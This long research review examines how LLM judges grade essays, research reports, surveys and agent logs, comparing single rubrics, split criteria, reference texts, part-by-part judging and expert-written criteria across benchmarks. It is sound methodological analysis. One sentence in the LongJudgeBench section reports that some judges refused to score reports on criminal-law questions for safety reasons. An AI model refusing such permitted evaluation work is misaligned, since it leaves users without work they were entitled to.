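Using more criteria and subcriteria did not consistently raise or lower the error. Averaged over judges and splitting models, the error was 0.112 for two criteria with two subcriteria each, 0.100 for three criteria with two each, 0.124 for three criteria with three each, and 0.117 for four criteria with three each. The choice of judge made more difference, with GPT-4.1 mini averaging 0.091, Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.123, and GPT-4o mini 0.128.

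Pooling all five judges on BioTAQ, Dev and colleagues found that the item-list method's error fell as the expert list for a question got longer. They suggest that it may handle long lists better than other methods. The evidence is limited because each length from 17 to 22 items occurs in only one question.

Arithmetic alone could produce some of this decline. Suppose an answer meets 40% of its items, and a judge wrongly passes 20% of the missing items and wrongly fails 5% of those present. With ten items, the total is on average 6 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.05 = 1 point too high. If the mistakes are independent, the error has a standard deviation of √(6 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 1.07 points. The table shows how the average error and the standard deviation, as shares of the maximum score, change with the number of items.

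| Items | Systematic error | Standard deviation of random error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A longer list can therefore reduce the error without making any single verdict more accurate, but it can't remove the effect of a lenient judge.

### Why splitting may have failed

One possible cause is that the model changed the rubric while splitting it. The published essay tree has two criteria with two subcriteria each, although the main text describes three subcriteria for each. One subcriterion rewards evidence "from source texts", which the expert rubric never mentions. Dev and colleagues told their human graders that the essays need no source text.

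The weights in the tree are 0.49 for structure and coherence, 0.28 for critical thinking, 0.15 for evidence and 0.08 for language. An essay with good evidence from the student's own experience could get a 1 for evidence instead of a 5. That would lower its total by 0.6 of a grade (4 × 0.15), nearly as much as the single rubric's average error. Dev and colleagues reviewed the trees and decided they needed no changes, so a quick human check may not catch this kind of mistake. Chen and colleagues similarly report that model-written criteria tend to favour surface features such as format and length over a task's unstated requirements.

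A weighted sum also can't express a condition that a text must meet to get any credit. The HarmBench rubric has several, such as that a response must be what the user requested and that a request for code requires actual code. If a model splits this rubric into harmfulness, detail and relevance to the request, with equal weights and scores from 0 to 3, a harmful, detailed response to some other request scores (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2. Under the original rubric it should get 0. Weighted totals also rarely reach either end of the scale, because all the parts must get the lowest score or all must get the highest. Yet whenever the three human graders agreed, the correct grade was 0 or 3. Both problems could help explain why splitting did so much worse on HarmBench than on the essays.

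The weights are another likely weakness because they depend on grades from o4-mini, which applied the original rubric to each synthetic text as a whole. Unless the expert changed many of those grades, the optimiser was training the tree to imitate o4-mini's overall grades, and a perfect imitation would be no better than using o4-mini with a single rubric.

*HD-Eval* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which inspired this method, had GPT-4 split a grading task into up to three layers of criteria, then trained a small model on half of the human-scored texts to combine the criterion scores. Liu and colleagues tested equal weights only to see what the trained combination added, though Dev and colleagues describe HD-Eval as weighting all subcriteria equally. The table gives correlations with human scores.

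| GPT-4 as judge | Summaries | Conversations | Texts written from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without splitting | 0.538 | 0.567 | 0.436 |
| Split, plain average | 0.555 | 0.600 | 0.406 |
| Split, trained on human scores | 0.617 | 0.616 | 0.510 |

With a plain average, splitting the criteria helped a little on two datasets and hurt on the third. Training on human scores improved results on all three. The version without splitting was not trained this way, so part of the final advantage may come from the human scores rather than the finer criteria. RAND's method kept the splitting but replaced most of the human information with synthetic grades.

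Dev and colleagues attribute the higher error on real essays to overfitting to the synthetic texts. In the grid search on synthetic texts, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.083 or 0.090 with two criteria of three subcriteria each, depending on which model did the splitting. On real essays its error was 0.142. However, synthetic essays may be easier to grade by any method. In another RAND study, *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o gave single grades to altered and synthetic versions of ten PERSUADE essays, with an average error of 0.23 of a grade. Its single-rubric error against expert grades of real essays was about 0.60 of a grade. Much of the gap between synthetic and real essays could therefore appear without any overfitting.

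Finally, the human grades themselves may have favoured the single rubric. Experts gave each essay an overall grade, and the HarmBench graders voted on whole responses. The single-rubric judge also gave an overall verdict, while the split judge had to reconstruct one from parts. Under the rubric, essay graders complete an analytic form before giving the overall grade, but they choose that grade themselves, without a formula. BioTAQ is the only dataset whose rubric scores separate items, and a finer method did best there. This pattern fits four datasets, which are too few to establish it.

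### Limits of the evidence

Mean absolute error doesn't show whether splitting the criteria worsened the judges' rankings or mainly changed how strictly they graded. In Kucia and colleagues' essay experiments, a longer rubric mainly changed strictness. If splitting did the same, a small set of human grades could correct much of the error. Dev and colleagues publish charts of each method's bias, but no correlations or rankings that would show which happened.

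The expert sets are small, especially for the item lists, with 48 answers and 70 logs, and only one expert graded each log. On BioTAQ, the two methods' confidence intervals overlap for every model, though only barely for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Persaud and colleagues had already called for a more rigorous study of automated grading on these questions, and they also named the order of steps as a problem in designing the rubrics. A sum of separate yes-or-no items captures order poorly, since an answer can contain every step in the wrong sequence.

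The comparison with human non-experts is smaller still, with three people per task. On the essays, administrative assistants graded 47 each and had an error of 0.159, against 0.134 for GPT-4.1 with the single rubric. On BioTAQ, research assistants each graded all 48 answers and had an error of 0.187, against 0.120 for GPT-4.1. With controls for individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was 3.0 points on the essays and 1.5 on BioTAQ, where it was not statistically significant. Both advantages are below the smallest differences that Dev and colleagues estimate the samples could reliably detect, which are 3.5 points for the essays and 8.0 for BioTAQ. This comparison doesn't test granularity either, because they ran it only for the single rubric.

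Cost is a weak objection to item lists. GPT-4.1 graded all of BioTAQ for about $0.16, while each human grader cost $240. Even if every answer needed 22 calls, each at the price of a single-rubric call, grading with an item list would cost about $3.50.

All five judges are also well behind current models, and Dev and colleagues excluded reasoning models because of their cost, speed and variable output. This matters most for the item lists, which depend on accurate single verdicts. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,452 difficult verdicts about whether a response followed one requirement of an instruction. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on met and unmet requirements, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 56.0% and GPT-4.1 63.1%, while the reasoning models Gemini 3 Pro and o3 scored 83.0% and 84.8%. The o3 result is less reliable, because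 the correct labels were verdicts on which o3 and another model had agreed. Newer models were not always better, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 55.7%.

Pan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when checking one requirement at a time than when checking the whole list together. This is consistent with RAND's results, because a single-rubric judge can return an accurate total even if it gets some items wrong. But the finding suggests that a stronger judge could narrow or reverse the small lead that the single rubric had over expert item lists on BioTAQ with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

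## Reports, surveys and stories: adding rubrics and reference texts on LongJudgeBench

RAND's school essays are far shorter than the research reports that LLM judges now grade. LongJudgeBench, released in June 2026, tests whether LLM judges assess longer texts more accurately with a rubric, a reference text or both. Each raised average accuracy, but rubrics made the judges worse on some tasks, and much of the gain on research reports seems to come from fewer ties.

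### Datasets and settings

Chen and colleagues took five of their six datasets from earlier work. For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts in 22 fields write research questions, then collected reports on them from AI research agents. *SurGE* (Su, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests systems that write surveys of scientific literature. Chen and colleagues made the sixth dataset, RealDeepResearch, because the public DeepResearch Bench reports with human scores are all in Chinese and in plain text. The new reports keep their tables, figures and layout.

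| Dataset | Texts | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports, four per question | Three experts scored coverage, insight, instruction following and readability |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports in Chinese and English, 16 per task | Two annotators scored structure, presentation and bias |
| SurGE | 164 computer science surveys, four per topic | Two experts ranked the four surveys on structure and again on content |
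| WritingPreferenceBench | 263 pairs of stories, poems, scripts and other creative texts | Professional evaluators scored creativity, style and emotional effect |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked answers | At least two people decided whether the answer matched a reference |
| MA | 90 comparisons of medical reviews | Eight graduate students compared the reviews' insight |

With the plain prompt, the judge reads the task and the text and gives a verdict. The other settings add a rubric, a reference text (such as a correct answer or a good report), or both. Seven models served as judges, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. One of them, Qwen3-32B, ran with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes eight configurations.

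On VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. On the other datasets, it is pairwise accuracy, which excludes pairs that people tied and counts a tie from the judge as an error. When the judge compares two texts directly, each pair is presented in both orders and the two results are averaged.

### Results by task

These are mean accuracies over the eight configurations. WritingPreferenceBench has no reference texts, so the overall mean leaves it out.

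| Task | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.548 | 0.708 | 0.627 | 0.703 |
| RealDeepResearch | 0.418 | 0.479 | 0.421 | 0.466 |
| Survey structure | 0.545 | 0.618 | 0.609 | 0.487 |
| Survey content | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.543 | 0.534 |
| Answer checking | 0.549 | 0.547 | 0.817 | 0.784 |
| Medical insight | 0.516 | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| Mean of the six rows | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.587 | 0.579 |
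| Creative writing | 0.58 | 0.58 | – | – |

Adding a reference gives the highest mean, but answer checking accounts for about three quarters of the gain. On that task, people labelled an answer correct if it matched the reference, so a judge given the reference only has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem. Without answer checking, adding a rubric gives the highest mean, at 0.555, compared with 0.541 for a reference, 0.537 for both and 0.522 for the plain prompt.

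The fall on medical insight is weak evidence against rubrics. Four points on 90 comparisons is only three or four comparisons per judge. The human labels can also reflect very slight preferences, because the eight students used a five-level scale and any average off the midpoint counted as a preference.

With the plain prompt, the judges also contradicted themselves when the two reviews were swapped, on 21% to 56% of these pairs depending on the model. On creative writing, the range was 11% (Kimi-K2.6) to 79% (GPT-4o-mini). A judge that picks the text in the same position both times gets one verdict right and one wrong, which pulls its accuracy towards 0.5 whatever the rubric contains.

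### How much of the gain comes from ties

Many of the errors behind the 0.418 accuracy on RealDeepResearch must be ties, or cases where the judge gave no valid score. Although that accuracy looks worse than guessing, every configuration's scores had a positive rank correlation with people's, which would be very unlikely if the judges had put most pairs in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues also published Kendall's tau-b, which penalises a judge's ties less than their accuracy measure does. These are the means over the eight configurations:

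| Mean tau-b | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| RealDeepResearch | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Survey structure | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Survey content | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

On both sets of research reports, the benefit of the rubric disappears. Kimi-K2.6 shows how this can happen. On DeepResearch Bench, its accuracy rose from 0.643 with the plain prompt to 0.720 with a rubric, while its tau-b fell from 0.478 to 0.440. If r is the share of pairs it got right and w the share it got wrong, and people had no ties, then

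tau-b = (r − w)/√(r + w)

Without the rubric, Kimi ranked 64.3% of pairs correctly and had a tau-b of 0.478, which together imply that it ranked about 20% incorrectly and tied about 15%. With the rubric, it ranked 72% correctly and had a tau-b of 0.44, which implies that it ranked the other 28% incorrectly and had no ties. If each tie earned half a point, Kimi's accuracy would be about 0.72 in both settings.

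The same calculation on the averages suggests that half credit would shrink the rubric's gain on DeepResearch Bench from 16 points to about 3. On RealDeepResearch, accuracy would be about 0.60 with or without the rubric. These estimates are rough because both measures are averages over tasks and some of the apparent ties are failed calls.

On surveys, by contrast, rubrics improved the ranking of structure on both measures but worsened the ranking of content on both. On content, tau-b fell for seven of the eight configurations. GPT-5.2 with a rubric had an accuracy of only 0.203 and a tau-b of −0.31. The negative tau-b means it ordered more pairs wrongly than correctly, so ties alone can't explain the low accuracy.

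### How fine the rubrics are

Chen and colleagues call their rubrics task-specific, but the appendix includes only the plain prompt, and the rubrics are in the released code. For DeepResearch Bench, the best guide to the rubrics is the method that Du and colleagues designed for the same reports. The plain prompts in the two papers are nearly identical, so LongJudgeBench probably reused Du and colleagues' criteria as well.

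In that method, a model reads the research question and writes criteria under four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It also sets a weight for each criterion and dimension. One example question is how remote work affects commercial property in large US cities and which investments to recommend. Its criteria for comprehensiveness include coverage of the effects on offices, shops and industrial space (weight 0.20) and of differences between cities (weight 0.15). The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10. Such a rubric is finer than a list of dimensions but coarser than a checklist, because a single criterion can cover vacancy rates, rents and valuations.

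Du and colleagues compared several versions of the method with experts' scores, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The rank correlations cover only the 37 questions (out of 50) on which the experts were reasonably consistent.

| Version | Pairs in the experts' order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.9% | 0.44 |
| Task-specific criteria, no reference | 66.6% | 0.51 |
| Fixed general criteria, with reference | 68.3% | 0.58 |
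| Task-specific criteria, with reference | 71.3% | 0.59 |

Task-specific criteria improved the rank correlation even without a reference, so the benefit here probably did not come only from breaking ties. With a reference in both cases, task-specific criteria gained only 3.0 points over general ones, or nine of the 300 pairs. Removing all the weights lowered the result by only 0.2 points.

Adding the reference to the task-specific criteria had a larger effect, a gain of 4.7 points. Du and colleagues chose the reference reports from the output of Gemini's research agent, one of the four agents under test, rather than from experts' writing. They added references because judges that scored reports in isolation tended to give them all high marks. On LongJudgeBench, adding a reference to the rubric brought no gain on the same reports.

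Criteria that a model wrote from the question alone lowered accuracy in Shen and colleagues' tests but helped here. One likely reason is that the experts scored the reports on the same four dimensions, so the criteria described what the experts were looking for. RealDeepResearch's annotators judged reports even more narrowly, scoring structure, presentation and bias without checking facts exhaustively. A judge asked only for "overall quality" might reasonably mark down a well-organised report full of errors, and could lose accuracy on LongJudgeBench for doing so.

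A mismatch in the other direction might explain the results on survey content. The experts ranked content by accuracy, coverage and depth. Su and colleagues' rubric for content scores each section on fluency, logic, redundancy, clarity and freedom from errors, which leaves out coverage and most of depth. If LongJudgeBench reused this rubric, the judges were scoring content largely on qualities the experts had not ranked it by, and adding more criteria of the same kind would not have helped.

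None of this tests criteria that people wrote for a particular research question, such as those of Sharma and colleagues, which a later section discusses.

### Two long answers that the judge overrated

Chen and colleagues describe two cases in which Qwen3-Max scored a long answer much higher than people did. In one, a user wants to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The difficulty is choosing the direction of the field. The answer is about 12,000 tokens long. Most of it covers the program's syntax, a different program and other general topics, and a few sentences address the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, and people scored it 5.87.

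A finer general rubric would probably not have caught this. Criteria for breadth, detail and background would have rewarded the padding. Even a criterion for answering the question would have had a limited effect. If the judge gave 2 on that criterion and 9.5 on each of three others, all weighted equally, the average would still be (2 + 3 × 9.5)/4 ≈ 7.6.

A task-specific item such as "explains how to choose the field's direction when the orientation is unknown" would identify the fault directly. It would need a large weight, because one of ten equal items can lower the score by at most a tenth of the scale. Writing it takes little expertise, since the user mentions the uncertain orientation in the question. A reference that focused on orientation might also help, but the judge could still give a high score because the two texts share so much general material.

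In the other case, a user asks how to implement Streamable HTTP, which Anthropic had recently released as a way for AI applications to communicate with outside tools. The answer, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly describes how Anthropic's Messages API sends a model's reply in pieces as the model produces it. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the answer 8.85, while people gave it 5.37.

A general rubric can't correct a judge that misunderstands the subject, because the misunderstanding affects the judge's score on every criterion. Rubric items written by a model with the same misunderstanding would make this worse by rewarding details of the wrong system. This case needs either an item from someone who knows the difference, such as "describes the protocol for connecting to tools, not streaming in the Messages API", or a correct reference. The advantage of a reference is that its author doesn't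 have to anticipate the mistake, but one from an AI research agent could contain the same error.

The size of the gaps is weaker evidence than it seems, since a judge that gives nearly every report a 9 can still rank them well. Scores like 9.26 and 8.85 also look more like weighted totals than single ratings. If so, Qwen3-Max already had a rubric in both cases, and the rubric didn't prevent the errors.

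### Longer texts and overlong prompts

Chen and colleagues tested whether length itself makes judging harder by dividing each dataset into four equal groups by length and running four of the stronger judges with the plain prompt. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, the surveys and answer checking. On DeepResearch Bench, accuracy was highest in the second-shortest group. On creative writing, some judges did better with longer texts, and the medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

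Even where accuracy fell, length may not be the cause. Each survey topic has one survey by people (about 23,000 tokens on average), two by elaborate AI systems (about 47,000 and 42,000) and one by a simple baseline system (about 2,000). The shortest pairs therefore compare the baseline survey with one of the others, usually the human survey, and should be easy to judge. The longest pairs mostly compare surveys by the two elaborate systems, which is probably a harder choice at any length. In answer checking, harder problems may also lead models to write longer solutions.

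Very long prompts can exceed the amount of text a model accepts. The four surveys on a topic average about 115,000 tokens together. Adding a reference as long as the human survey would bring the prompt to about 138,000 tokens, above GPT-4o-mini's limit of 128,000. Some judges also refused to score reports for safety reasons, mainly on questions about criminal law. Chen and colleagues count both kinds of failure as wrong answers.

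Overflow was most common when the prompt combined the texts with a rubric and a reference, so it may be one reason why accuracy on survey structure fell from 0.618 with a rubric to 0.487 with both. It isn't the only reason, because Kimi-K2.6 accepts much longer prompts than GPT-4o-mini, yet its tau-b on survey structure fell from 0.54 with a rubric to −0.05 with both. At that level, its rankings were unrelated to the experts', which suggests that a long reference can distract a judge even when it fits in the prompt.

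## Reports with planted errors: judging the whole or judging parts

On LongJudgeBench, the judges always read whole texts, and only the guidance changed. A judge can also read a report in parts, but experimenters often introduce a finer rubric at the same time. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) test the two changes separately. They plant an error in a text and check whether the judge scores the altered version lower.

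### Planting the errors

The reports in the REFLECT benchmark come from AI research agents. A language model rewrites one passage of a report to introduce a chosen type of error and leaves the rest unchanged. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing then check that the original passage lacks the error, that the new passage has it, and that the rewriting caused no other major fault. They agreed with a kappa of 0.86. The benchmark has 200 pairs of reports, spread almost evenly over seven types of error. Any other flaws in an original report also appear in its altered version.

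Some of the changes are tiny. In one report "selenate" becomes "selenite", a different compound, and in another "admits" becomes "admit".

The judge scores each version separately and succeeds only if it scores the original higher, so a tie counts as a failure. This tests whether the judge detects errors, not whether it agrees with human preferences. A person could reasonably give a long report the same grade with or without one grammatical error. The annotators confirmed that the errors were present, but they did not say which version readers would prefer.

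### Results for reports

The judge read either the whole report or parts of it. It gave either one overall score or separate scores on several dimensions, which Wang and colleagues averaged. The figures are the percentage of planted errors each judge detected.

| Judge | Whole, one score | Parts, one score | Whole, dimensions | Parts, dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 25.4 | 14.5 | 34.0 |
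| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 | 37.6 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0 | 34.8 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5 | 23.2 | 32.5 | 56.9 |

Judging parts and scoring dimensions each helped every judge, and for the two strongest judges each change made the other more useful. For Gemini, judging parts added 10.7 points and scoring dimensions added 20.0. Adding those gains together would give a detection rate of 43.2%, but the combination detected 56.9% of errors. GPT-5.4's separate gains of 2.8 and 6.0 points would add up to a rate of 40.8%, but the combination reached 55.3%. This is probably because a judge with a specific question about accuracy can check every claim in a short passage but not in a whole report. For Qwen3-32B, however, the combination reached only 45.5%, below the 62.6% that its separate gains would add up to.

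GPT-5.4's 2.8-point gain from judging parts alone amounts to five or six reports out of 200, which could easily be chance. The conditions also may not cover the same pairs. If all 200 pairs were included, every result would be a multiple of 0.5%, but six of the eight results for judging parts are not, so some pairs are probably missing.

The dimensions also had a built-in advantage because they closely match the kinds of error the judge had to find. Wang and colleagues group the planted errors under relevance, faithfulness, expression and synthesis, and the dimensions they mention for reports are relevance, factuality, expression and synthesis. A rubric that matched the errors less closely would probably help less.

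### When dimensions made detection worse

REFLECT also includes agent logs with planted errors. These logs record an AI agent's planning, searches and reasoning before it writes its answer. Here, a judge of parts scores a single step but also sees all the earlier steps. These results cover 140 pairs of logs with errors in the agent's reasoning.

| Judge | Whole, one score | Steps, one score | Whole, dimensions | Steps, dimensions |
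|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 56.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 55.7 | 24.1 | 55.4 |

Judging steps brought nearly all of the improvement. Once the judges were scoring steps, adding dimensions made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and it cut Qwen3-32B's detection from 34.3% to 21.4%. Wang and colleagues argue that a judge scoring dimensions must locate evidence across a long log, tell similar dimensions apart and keep several scores consistent, and that this extra work adds noise when the judge is weak.

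The comparison is fair because the two prompts for the logs list the same qualities and differ only in the form of the answer, which is either a single score or a score for each dimension. But the difference in scales could also explain the result. The single score runs from 1 to 10, while each dimension runs from 1 to 5, so a flaw that lowers an overall 8 to a 7 may be too small to lower a 4 to a 3 on any dimension.

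The choice of dimensions may also matter. The three dimensions for steps are relevance, quality and contribution, and none directly measures whether a step is true. A quarter of the planted errors are fabricated evidence, and an invented statistic can look like a useful contribution. The single-score prompt for steps doesn't mention truth either, but a judge giving one overall score has more freedom to consider it.

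### Errors that each view misses

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 and Gemini on each type of error. Judging parts worked better for omissions and local faults, such as missing evidence and poor wording, while judging the whole worked better for topic drift in reports and shallow reflection in agent logs.

One omission is in a report on machine learning in investment, in its description of the Black-Litterman model for choosing a portfolio. The original explains that the model starts with the returns implied by the market and updates them with the investor's views, which it treats as new data. The altered passage mentions the returns and the views but doesn't explain how the update works. A judge reading only this passage sees that the method isn't explained, but in the whole report the gap is a few missing sentences among many. The altered passage is also much shorter, and some readers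 might prefer it.

Drift from the topic is harder to notice when a passage is read on its own. In a report on the institutional drivers of digital technology in Ethiopian universities, the original passage argues that one-off directives during the pandemic couldn't replace lasting institutional readiness. The altered version discusses badly designed learning software and the mental load on students. This is a sensible point about digital education and looks out of place only among paragraphs about institutions.

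In one example of shallow reflection, an agent is looking for studies of young men's colour preferences in clothing. In the original log, it writes that its first search was too broad and plans a search for surveys. In the altered log, it only restates its goal, which can be a reasonable step in itself. But the later steps are the same in both logs, so a judge that reads the whole altered log can detect that the next search changes direction for no stated reason.

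Each of these three types has only 28 to 40 pairs, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

### A test that suits local judging

Each error in REFLECT lies within one passage or step, so few require a judge to compare distant parts of a report. Even its published example of incoherence is a single sentence that swaps two recommendations.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in financial documents, including contradictions between separate passages. One text gives passenger growth as 10.9%, while a later table shows 5.7%. A judge that reads the two passages separately can't find this error, and a judge that reads the whole document may still miss it. GPT-4o's F1 was 52.3% for errors that need only general knowledge and 38.0% for errors that need financial reasoning, which include such contradictions.

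REFLECT's way of scoring parts may also favor local judging. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they divided the reports or combined the scores of the parts. If they compared only the scores for the altered passage, the judge didn't have to find the error. Someone grading a new report doesn't know where the errors are and has to score every part.

Suppose an error lowers one part's score by 1 point, and every score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the judge scores only the altered part in each version, the original scores higher 99% of the time. If the judge scores 20 parts of each version and compares the totals, the standard deviation of the difference grows to 0.3 × √40 = 1.9 points, and the original scores higher only about 70% of the time.

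### Ties and noise

The strict scoring rule makes it hard to tell a sensitive judge from a noisy one. A judge that gave each version a random whole number from 1 to 10 would tie on 10% of pairs and "detect" 45% of the errors, more than GPT-5.4 detected in whole reports, with or without dimensions. A judge that gave every report an 8 would detect none, although it would be no worse at telling the versions apart.

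Ties are probably common when judges give whole reports a single score. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepResearch RewardBench* that such scores often cluster at 80 and 85 out of 100. Scoring dimensions separately should produce fewer ties, because in the prompts for whole logs the mean of four scores from 1 to 5 has 17 possible values, while the single score has ten.

Much of the rubric gain on LongJudgeBench came from fewer ties. Wang and colleagues don't publish tie rates, so it isn't possible to calculate how much of their improvement did too. In the most extreme case, all of Gemini's failures with whole reports and one score were ties, and all its failures with parts and dimensions were wrong orderings. With half credit for each tie, its accuracy would be 12.5% + 87.5%/2 = 56.3% with whole reports and still 56.9% with parts, so the rise from 12.5% to 56.9% would shrink to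 0.6 points. This case is unlikely, but it is consistent with the published figures.

### Comparisons with human judgements

Other studies compare judges with people while varying the amount of text. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025) tested three judges on translations in which people had marked the errors, using texts that averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens. With longer texts, the judges found fewer errors in the same material, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked translation systems less accurately.

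Showing the judge the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time largely solved the problem. This keeps the context while narrowing the task, although the judge can't penalise a sentence the translator left out. Domhan and Zhu also found that better rankings don't require detecting more errors. A version of GPT-4o they trained on human annotations flagged fewer errors than the other methods on the two shorter lengths but still ranked the systems accurately.

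For whole books, the evidence is weaker. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, compared judges' scores with average reader ratings on 150 recent novels. Kendall's tau was 0.055 when GPT-4o read each book in one pass, but this includes only the books short enough to fit in its prompt. Averaging scores for separate chapters gave 0.152, and scoring a summary with a few excerpts gave 0.134. With 150 books, the standard error of tau is about 0.05, so the gap between the chapter and summary methods is too small to show that either is better.

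The result from summaries suggests that scoring by chapter did better than scoring in one pass mainly because the judge processed less text at once, not because it picked up more detail. Training had a larger effect than either method. A small model that Yang and Jin trained on reader reviews reached 0.277 from summaries alone.

The best amount to judge at once can also depend on the question. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used logs of real failures by teams of AI agents, in which experts had identified the agent responsible and the decisive step. On logs from one hand-built team, GPT-4o named the right agent in 57.0% of cases when it read the whole log and 36.0% when it went step by step. A judge going step by step stops at the first mistake it sees, which may not be the decisive one.

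Judging step by step identified the exact step more often than judging the whole log, at 7.9% against 4.4%, but the difference was only about two logs. The gap was clearer on shorter logs from automatically built teams. When the judge knew the correct answer to the task, it found the right step in 25.5% of cases going step by step and 12.5% using the whole log.

### The cost of judging parts

The cost depends mainly on how much context goes with each part. Take a report of 10,000 tokens in 20 equal parts, and ignore the instructions:

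| Text in each call | Total tokens read |
|---|---|
| The whole report, once | 10,000 |
| One part alone | 10,000 |
| One part and everything before it | 105,000 |
| The whole report, with a question about one part | 200,000 |

Judging each part alone costs little, but the judge lacks the context it needs to notice drift or contradictions. If the judge gets that context with every part, the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of parts. Domhan and Zhu point out that prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of repeated text, reduces this cost.

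On the hand-built team's logs, Zhang and colleagues found that judging the whole log used 17,106 tokens on average, while judging it step by step used 87,720. A combined method first identified the agent from the whole log, then searched that agent's steps. With GPT-4o, it found the exact step in 12.3% of cases, more than either method alone, but used 149,177 tokens.

In REFLECT, more expensive settings generally detected more errors, but Wang and colleagues don't break the cost down by number of parts. Scoring several dimensions in one call adds only a few tokens to the judge's answer. For three of the four judges, doing this on whole reports raised detection more than splitting the text did, though the close match between the dimensions and the planted errors probably accounts for some of the gain.

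## Criteria written by experts compared with criteria written by models

The dimensions in REFLECT suggest that the content of criteria may matter more than their number. A rubric for a single question is usually finer-grained than a general one, but it also contains its author's knowledge of what a good answer needs. Some experiments help separate the effects of granularity and knowledge by keeping the same judge and changing the wording or the author of the criteria.

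### How people wrote ResearchRubrics

ResearchRubrics, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 per question. For each entry, one person drafted the question and its criteria. A second reviewed the draft and revised it with the first until both approved, and a third made an independent final check. No model drafted the criteria, because reviewers who start from a model's list may let that list determine what they consider important.

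Most criteria cover explicit requests or implicit requirements. An implicit requirement is something a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. Other criteria cover references, clarity, instruction following and the synthesis of sources.

Nine annotators graded 303 reports by research agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Three LLM judges graded the same reports, marking one criterion at a time as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The table gives macro F1 between judge and human verdicts, averaged over the three agents.

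| Judge | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.723 | 0.546 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.734 | 0.529 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.735 | 0.561 |

The two-level figures count "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removes every disagreement between those two verdicts. Partial credit raised the three agents' scores by 6 to 8 points and left their ranking unchanged.

Judges and people disagreed slightly more often about references and synthesis, relative to the number of criteria in each category. They disagreed less often about mandatory criteria than optional ones. These figures all measure how well a judge applies criteria that people wrote. Sharma and colleagues report no overall human grades for the reports, so it isn't known whether the weighted totals match readers' preferences.

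### Short examples and long elaborations

Many of the criteria include a few examples in brackets. To measure their effect, Sharma and colleagues had a model delete the examples and change nothing else. In a separate test, a model expanded each original criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words, adding facts, definitions and examples. Applied to an item from the bus report, the changes might look like this (the wording is invented):

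| Version | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Examples removed | Cites a city that has already switched |
| Original | Cites a city that has already switched (e.g., Shenzhen) |
| Expanded by a model | Cites at least one city that has already switched from diesel to electric buses (e.g., Shenzhen), including the size of its fleet, the dates of the change, the cost of vehicles and chargers, the source of funding and the measured effect on emissions, and explains how far its climate and routes resemble those of the present city |

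The next table gives macro F1 for each agent's reports. The judge was evidently Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the figures for the original criteria are identical to its results in the main test.

| Reports and grading | Examples removed | Original | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, two levels | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini, two levels | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI, two levels | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
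| Perplexity, three levels | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Gemini, three levels | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| OpenAI, three levels | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

The examples raised agreement by 1.2 to 3.6 points. Expansion lowered it by 15 to 22 points, close to the level expected from guessing (about 0.5 with two levels and 0.3 with three).

However, a judge can have a low macro F1 without guessing. Suppose people mark 60 of 100 items as met, and a strict judge passes 20 of those 60 and 3 of the other 40. People agree with 87% of this judge's passes, but its macro F1 is only 0.56. The expanded criteria would make any judge stricter. For example, a report that correctly names Shenzhen but gives no other details meets the first two versions of the bus item and fails the third.

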